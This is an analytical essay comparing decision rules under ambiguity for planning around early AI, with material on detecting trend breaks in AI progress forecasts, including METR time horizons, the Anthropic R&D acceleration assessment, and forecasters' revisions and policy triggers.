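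*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) defines robust satisficing as choosing the option that meets a standard of what is good enough under the widest set of circumstances. If the government will accept an expected loss of up to 15, preparing is good enough as long as the chance of early AI is no more than 25%, while waiting is good enough only up to 15%, so preparing is more robust. If the government will accept a loss of no more than 12, the limits fall to 10% for preparing and 12% for waiting, so waiting is more robust. The recommendation switches from preparing to waiting when the maximum acceptable loss falls below 12.5.

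Analysts at RAND based a method called Robust Decision Making on similar ideas. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes how two of them used it to compare carbon taxes, subsidies for low-energy technology, and a combination of the two. They simulated an economy under 1,611 combinations of parameter values, then focused on the five parameters that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret. The combined policy could do better than taxes alone if people's preferences varied and the new technology either became more productive as more people used it or its users learned something from it. In the method's last step, analysts search for combinations of values that would overturn their advice and use these to design better policies.

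Mogensen and Thorstad also raise the objection that an analyst has to measure sets of futures to say that one option works in a "wider" set than another. That measure looks much like a probability distribution, which the analyst is supposed to lack. In the AI decision, for example, someone who compares 25% with 15% treats every percentage point in the range as equally important. Mogensen and Thorstad think the objection may have an answer.

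### The same advice from ordinary probabilities

The government can also reach this advice by ordinary expected value. Suppose it gives the model a 20% chance of failing, and thinks early AI would have a 30% chance if it did. The overall probability is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%

At 14%, preparing is worth −12.8 and waiting −14, so the government prepares. It reaches this choice by reserving some probability for model failure, without needing any special attitude to ambiguity. If the 30% stays fixed, any reserve above 12.5% leads to the same choice.

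Supporters of the newer rules reply that the 20% and 30% may be made up. Berger, Berger and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty and decision-making during a crisis*, complain that the Bayesian approach makes policymakers state probabilities without telling them which ones are sensible, and never lets them say "I don't know". The complaint is fair, but the government would also have to make up the range, curve, penalty or standard that their preferred rules need instead. People can at least compare a reserve with how often past models failed.

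### Who chooses the range

Under maxmin, only the top of the government's range affects the decision. The government waits if the range is 5% to 12% but prepares if it is 5% to 13%. An official who wants a particular answer can get it by moving the top of the range by one percentage point.

Berger and colleagues show how much such choices can matter with the example of a government deciding in early 2020 how long to close schools, with almost no evidence about how COVID-19 spread among children. If the virus spreads like influenza, mostly between children, the best closure is 20 weeks. If children hardly transmit it, as in some earlier coronavirus outbreaks, it is best not to close schools at all. In an intermediate model, the best closure is 10 weeks.

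| Rule | Length of closure |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with equal weight on each model | 10 weeks |
| Smooth ambiguity, with equal weights and a logarithmic curve | 12 weeks |
| Maxmin over two sets of weights, one of which rules out the zero-benefit model | 13 weeks |
| Maxmin over the three models | 20 weeks |

The 20-week result relies on treating the influenza-like model as the worst one, which makes sense if the government counts all the harm from the epidemic. If it counts only the net benefit of closing schools, the worst model is the one where closure achieves nothing, and the maxmin choice is to keep schools open. The government therefore has to decide what its payoffs measure before it can know which choice is cautious.

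In Ghirri and colleagues' climate study, cautious decision rules also moved emissions targets in different directions. The study combined five models of the economy and energy system with two ways of estimating climate damage. Maxmin led to looser targets than expected utility, because cutting emissions was very expensive in one of the five models. Fear of misspecification led to stricter targets than maxmin, because the uncertainty about damage grows rapidly as the planet warms. Removing that uncertainty made the targets noticeably looser.

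*Epidemic responses under uncertainty* finds a similar split. Doubt about how dangerous a disease is makes the best quarantine stricter, while doubt about the economic cost makes it looser. On balance a cautious planner is stricter, because underestimating an epidemic leads to runaway growth in infections and permanent loss of life, while the economic damage from quarantine is more temporary. A similar argument may apply to AI if being unprepared does permanent harm and preparing too soon mostly wastes money. The argument is much weaker if preparing can also do permanent harm.

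The rules can still be useful despite these examples. In *Navigating uncertainty* (2021), a summary of the pandemic work, Valentina Bosetti accepts that choosing a rule is hard but says the approach can "help weed out bad solutions". Her co-author Massimo Marinacci suggests that policymakers check whether any formal rule would justify what they already want to do. Under that test, a minister who wants to wait would have to argue that the chance of early AI is below 12.5% or that the payoffs are wrong, rather than only pointing out that the forecast is uncertain.

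### Plans that change halfway

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think Ellsberg's choices are a mistake, because a person who makes them will behave oddly once new information arrives. With Ellsberg's urn, for example, someone using maxmin prefers a bet on "red or yellow", worth $6.67, to a bet on "black or yellow", worth $3.33. Suppose that after the draw, but before the bet is final, a referee will announce whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the probability of red is between zero and two-thirds, and the probability of black is between one-third and one, so someone using maxmin now prefers black and will switch to "black or yellow".

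Someone who can foresee this would pay up to $3.33 for the referee to stay silent. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider it absurd to pay to avoid free information, and an ordinary Bayesian never would. They also show that such a person, again unlike an ordinary Bayesian, may let sunk costs affect a later choice.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these results reflect basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. In the urn example, the person refuses the information to stick to a plan they prefer. This explains the behaviour, but refusing information is a poor policy for a government, which will receive new evidence about AI every month. A government that uses maxmin can reduce the problem by deciding in advance how it will respond to likely news, but it then has to keep to that plan even when applying maxmin again would lead to a different choice.

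Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offer a simpler explanation for Ellsberg's choices. In everyday life, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged it, so suspicion is sensible, and people carry that habit over to an urn that nobody has rigged. By this argument, ambiguity aversion is a sound response when somebody can influence the odds and a mistake otherwise. A forecast of AI progress is usually closer to the unrigged urn, but a company's estimate of the risk from its own model is closer to the bet that may be rigged, because the company chose the tests and decides what to publish.

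### A state missing from the table

The table so far has only two columns. Suppose someone points out a third possibility, that preparing could backfire. For instance, a government's alarm about AI might convince its rivals that a race has begun, and they might rush out unsafe systems. In that case preparing leads to a loss of 200, and waiting leads to no loss. The government gives this possibility a 2% chance, which it subtracts from the probability of the "late" column. For the rules that use ranges, it uses a range from zero to 10%.

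| Rule | Prepare / wait, before | Prepare / wait, with backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, 10% chance of early AI | −12 / −10 | −15.8 / −10 |
| Expected value, 14% chance after the reserve | −12.8 / −14 | −16.6 / −14 |
| Maxmin | −16 / −30 | −35 / −30 |
| Half worst case, half best case | −13.5 / −17.5 | −23 / −17.5 |
| Smooth ambiguity | −12.2 / −14.1 | −15.9 / −14.1 |
| Misspecification penalty, λ = 100 | −12.2 / −15.9 | −22.7 / −15.9 |
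| Largest regret (lower is better) | 10 / 70 | 200 / 70 |
| Highest chance of early AI that keeps the expected loss within 15 (higher is better) | 25% / 15% | 6% / 15% |

Seven of the eight rules previously favoured preparing, but all eight now favour waiting. If the loss from backfiring were 60 instead of 200, the same seven would favour preparing again. With a loss of 200, the government that uses a 14% chance of early AI switches to waiting once the probability of backfiring exceeds about 0.6%. Under maxmin, the switch happens only once the top of the range for that probability exceeds about 7%.

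None of the rules showed that the backfire state was missing before someone added it. Hansen and Sargent's rule is meant for people who fear their model is wrong, but its penalty becomes infinite for any distribution that gives a positive probability to something the model rules out, so the imaginary opponent can make early AI more likely but can't introduce the backfire. Maxmin and minimax regret also use only the states in the table. A reserve for model failure can change the probabilities of the listed states, but it can't supply the payoffs of an unlisted one.

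The government could add a column called "something else", but it would have to guess how well each option would do in that case. If it guesses that both would do equally badly, the column adds nothing to the difference between their expected values. If it guesses that preparing would do better, it has assumed part of the answer.

Mogensen and Thorstad mention one possible solution, though they aren't sure whether to endorse it. Options that do acceptably in all the scenarios people have thought of may also be more likely to avoid catastrophe in the ones they haven't. This seems plausible for preparations that a government can redirect to many kinds of emergency, such as expert staff and testing laboratories. It is less plausible for detailed rules written for one scenario.

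### RAND's advice on planning for AGI

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning for one date. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, because it is plausible and would be very serious. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating early AGI the same way.

They do not accept the usual argument that preparing too much always does less harm than preparing too little. The backfire column matters in practice because hasty regulation could favour large companies over new ones, concentrate power in a few laboratories by restricting open-source AI, and hamper the use of AI for defence. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that never happened. Taken to extremes, the usual argument could also justify almost any spending on precautions.

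Sarma and colleagues suggest looking first for measures that are worthwhile no matter when AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Other measures depend on assumptions about timing. Strict safety requirements in the near future make sense only if AGI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it isn't. They want governments to state these assumptions openly and revisit them as evidence comes in.

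They also recommend different timing for different policies. Security measures should be based on what AI systems can demonstrably do, even before companies sell them, and on the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for research should continue steadily. Help for workers can respond to measured job losses, but governments need to set up the programmes beforehand because legislation takes years.

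Looking for a better option can be more productive than arguing about how cautious to be, as the worked decision shows. Suppose the government finds preparations that are partly useful even if AI comes late, so that preparing costs 5 in that case instead of 10. The break-even probability falls from 12.5% to 6.7%. Expected value at the model's estimate of 10% now favours preparing, so the government no longer has to choose between decision rules.

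Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many preparations would not be ready in time if AGI arrived within a few years. If preparing reduced the loss from early AI only to 65 rather than 30, the break-even probability would rise to 22%. This favours measures that work quickly, but it doesn't rule out slow ones. If there is a 20% chance that advanced AI arrives before a five-year project produces results, and the project is worthless in that case, it still keeps 80% of its expected value. A government with many projects can fund both kinds.

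The advice doesn't determine how much to spend or which scenarios are plausible enough to plan for. A planner who leaves out AGI arriving next year, or the backfire scenario, has made a rough probability judgement without writing it down.

### Whether forecasts should include caution

A forecaster who thinks the chance of early AI is 10% should report 10%, not a more cautious 30%, even if being unprepared would do great harm. The main reason is that people use the same forecast for different decisions. Suppose a university is considering a ten-year training programme that costs 80 and is worth 100 if AI comes late, but nothing if it comes early. If the chance of early AI is 10%, the programme has an expected gain of 10. At 30% it has an expected loss of 10, so a figure raised to make a safety agency more cautious would lead the university to cancel a worthwhile programme.

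Shading the figure can also lead to double counting. A government that uses maxmin will build its own range around the 30% without knowing that the forecaster has already allowed for the worst case. The retailer's staff made a similar mistake when they confused sales forecasts with stock decisions.

A forecaster who reserves probability for model failure believes that early AI has the 14% chance used in the worked decision, but doesn't believe the 30% figure.

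On the other side, readers often remember only the headline number. An official who reads "10%" may take it to mean "it won't happen", and a forecaster who foresees this might think a higher figure would mislead less. Forecasters also can't keep values out entirely, because they have to decide how much evidence to require before including a possibility, and that reasonably depends on how much harm missing it would do. The New York Fed's economists required too much evidence before including a fall in house prices.

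The harm an error could cause is a good reason to search harder for omissions and to report unlikely dangers prominently, but not to change a probability after the search is over. Manski's *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* argues for forthright communication of uncertainty, and notes that during the pandemic people acknowledged the uncertainties in words but seldom measured them well. For AI, a forecaster could publish the model's 10%, the 14% after the reserve and the range of 5% to 30%, and explain where each comes from. If the forecaster knows the government's payoffs, publishing the break-even figure of 12.5% also helps, because officials may find it easier to judge whether the chance is above that than to agree on its exact value.

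## Detecting a break and revising the forecast

After publishing a forecast, a forecaster has to decide when a surprise in new data means that the trend has changed. With a more sensitive rule, the forecaster stops using a broken trend sooner, but also gets more false alarms and may abandon a sound trend because of them.

### The cumulative sum test

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a test for noticing when a factory's output has drifted. It works on forecasts too:

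1. Subtract the forecast from each new outcome, and divide the error by the usual size of the noise.
2. Subtract a small allowance k, often half the smallest shift worth detecting.
3. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative.
4. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold h.

In symbols, with e for the latest error and S for the total,

new S = max(0, old S + e − k)

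Chance errors mostly cancel, while small errors in the same direction add up. A second total with the signs reversed detects slowdowns.

Suppose the doubling time of METR's time horizon falls from seven months to four. The old trend falls behind by 0.107 doublings each month (1/4 − 1/7), which adds up to a whole doubling after about nine months. But the measurement error for a single system is also about one doubling, so chance alone puts one system in six at least that far above the trend. A forecaster who looks at one system at a time could easily miss the break for most of a year.

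Suppose METR measures a new leading system every two months, and k is 0.5. Without noise, the errors are 0.21, 0.43, 0.64 and so on. The total stays at zero for four months, then reaches 0.5 after eight, 1.9 after twelve and 4.1 after sixteen.

| Threshold h | Alarm after the break | Average time between false alarms if the trend holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 months | About 2 years |
| 2 | 14 months | 6 or 7 years |
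| 4 | 16 months | More than 50 years |

(The last column uses a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed errors.)

Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 delays the alarm by only two months, because the gap keeps widening. The delay is longer when the trend jumps once and then resumes its old pace. If the jump is one doubling, the alarm comes after 10 months with the lower threshold and 18 months with the higher one.

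False alarms are more frequent in real data than the table suggests, because the errors for successive systems are related. The old trend is also only an estimate. If the doubling time had always been 166 days, the low end of METR's interval, a forecast based on 207 days would fall almost half a doubling further behind each year without any break. An alarm shows that the forecast is failing, but the forecaster still has to find out why.

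### Faster growth since 2024

The best-documented break is in time horizons. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of three and a half months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old pace. METR's suite tests only coding, which AI companies work especially hard to improve, so progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

The doubling time had been about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 so far in 2025 when Redwood Research suggested another reading. The data also fitted a single jump when o3 came out, followed by something close to the old pace. A jump of one doubling brings every later milestone forward by seven months, while a fall in the doubling time from seven months to four cuts the remaining wait by three-sevenths. Nine months after the break, both readings predict the same horizon, and they differ by one doubling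 only after about nine more. By spring 2026, Redwood Research put the doubling time for 2025 at roughly three and a half months, which favours a lasting fall in the doubling time over a single jump.

In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox suggests that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 may have caused the change, and adds that an Epoch AI chart covering a range of benchmarks points in a similar direction. The Epoch AI chart is useful support because it doesn't depend on METR's tasks.

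Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Suppose its best score has been rising by 15 points a year, and a new system then scores five points above that trend, or four months ahead of it. If another company's system matched that score within weeks, the gain would be unlikely to be a quirk of one model. But the two scores would be too close together in time to show whether progress had jumped once or started growing faster.

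The growth rate of a combined total can also rise when the growth rates of its parts stay the same. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's. A break test on total revenue could therefore indicate a break even if neither company's growth rate had changed.

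### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks for a break at one company. Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and studied its internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period already includes most of the faster growth since 2024, so this would be a further break.

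The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On that analysis, chance is a poor explanation for the difference. But other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

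In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same growth rate before and after, but argues that the internal models rule this out. Mowshowitz reports that adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders who test only released models might therefore detect a break months late.

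*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Readers can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

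METR saw this withheld evidence, which gives its conclusion more weight than the public figures alone would. But METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so readers should treat the 80% as one informed judgement. The assessment doesn't establish how much faster AI is improving at messier work, where success is harder to score.

### How the AI Futures Project responded

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project began planning quarterly updates. In the first, Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, a shift of about a year and a half each. Both had lowered their estimates of how long time horizons currently take to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. They cited METR's revised task suite, new models that had stayed on the faster trend, and further analysis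 of the older data. If an Automated Coder were ten doublings away, Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time alone would bring it forward by 15 months.

METR's assessment led to another revision, which the group published within a week instead of waiting for the next quarter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is now progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this by November below 4%. Everyone in the group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029.

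To get new dates, they reran the old model and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

This filter treats the 1.7 as known, although METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster who gave something a 4% chance needs evidence 24 times as probable if it is true as if it is false to raise that chance to 50%. METR's public figures may not be that strong. But a forecaster who had reserved 20% for the model being wrong, and gave such a speed-up a 30% chance in that case and 4% otherwise, would have started at 9% and needed evidence only ten times as probable.

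A reserve for model failure thus lets a forecaster learn faster from a surprise. It also weakens the case for the February 2027 date, because the simulations that passed the filter came from a model that had just missed the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion. Until they find the reason, the simpler extrapolations seem to deserve at least as much weight as the model.

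### Learning or chasing noise

At the beginning of 2025, Redwood Research gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated by about the start of 2029. It lowered this to 15% after GPT-5 came out, and a reader asked whether it had overreacted to a single model. In spring 2026 it raised the estimate to a little under 30%.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives a sensible reason for the later change. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both beaten expectations, but this meant little by itself because some releases are bound to be large jumps. Opus 4.6 then beat expectations again. A cumulative sum test similarly gives little weight to one surprise and much more to several in the same direction.

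Probability theory offers a rough check on whether a forecaster revises too much. If a forecaster uses all the available evidence, nobody can predict the direction of the next revision. The squares of the revisions, from a first forecast of p to the final outcome, should then add up on average to p × (1 − p). For a first forecast of 25%, that is 0.1875. Redwood Research's revisions of 10 and about 15 percentage points add up to about 0.0325, or 17% of that total, over a little less than a third of the forecast period. These don't look like overreactions to noise, though two revisions are too few to be sure.

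Revisions that keep going in the same direction suggest that forecasters are revising too slowly, as with the IMF's inflation forecasts. AI forecasters seem to have made the same mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that nearly all of them had predicted too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off, while the leaders of AI companies predicted slightly too much progress. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated benchmark scores. The machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

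This record supports making larger revisions when progress beats a forecast. But a forecaster who learns from it to expect progress to beat the forecast every time will be wrong as soon as progress slows.

Some revisions depend mostly on how the forecaster combines the data. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the *AI 2027* scenario's pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. But they had grouped the predictions into categories, and averaging the individual predictions would have given 75% from the start, with a median of 84%. Changing the averaging method would therefore have moved the estimate at least as much as five months of new data did. They explained why they preferred the categories, but a forecaster who fixes the method before seeing the results is less able to choose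 one that gives a convenient answer.

### Triggers set in advance

Sarma and colleagues argue that annual reviews are too slow if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s. They want governments to decide in advance which observations will make them reassess their plans. Their two examples are AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Either should lead a government to revise the assumptions behind its longer timelines.

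They also warn against trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on benchmarks meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People find it hard to define trip wires beforehand and argue about what they mean afterwards. A trip wire should start a review and leave its outcome open.

AI has met the first trigger, at least for software that is easy to check. Redwood Research describes tests from spring 2026 in which AI systems completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on each of two large software projects. A person spent an hour or two writing guidance and sometimes had to remind the AI to keep going. The code quality was low, and on less clearly specified projects, poor judgement still held the systems back.

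Whether AI has met the second depends on how one measures a share of research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. AI speeds up software research but not the growth of computing power, so software progress must become two to three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Researchers also need computation for experiments, which AI's labour can't replace. If labour and computation matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that labour must speed up about tenfold, with great uncertainty.

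A tenfold speed-up requires AI to save at least 90% of the time the work used to take, so by that measure AI has passed the 50% mark. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, the low end of METR's range, the same reasoning implies a labour speed-up of about twofold, which saves about half the time.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure. But METR (2026) had judged an earlier staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. The share is probably still below half when measured by importance. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself.

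Anthropic's safety policy has its own trigger, which applies if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic's public report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called exceeding two plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already crossed it.

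A sharp threshold leads to such disputes when the measurement is rough. If we treat METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a probability distribution around 1.9, the chance that the true factor exceeds 2 is roughly 40%. That would have set off a trigger requiring a 25% chance, but not one requiring more than 50%. Whoever writes the trigger should choose the required probability beforehand by weighing the harm from a false alarm against the harm from a late one, and should have someone outside the company take the measurement.
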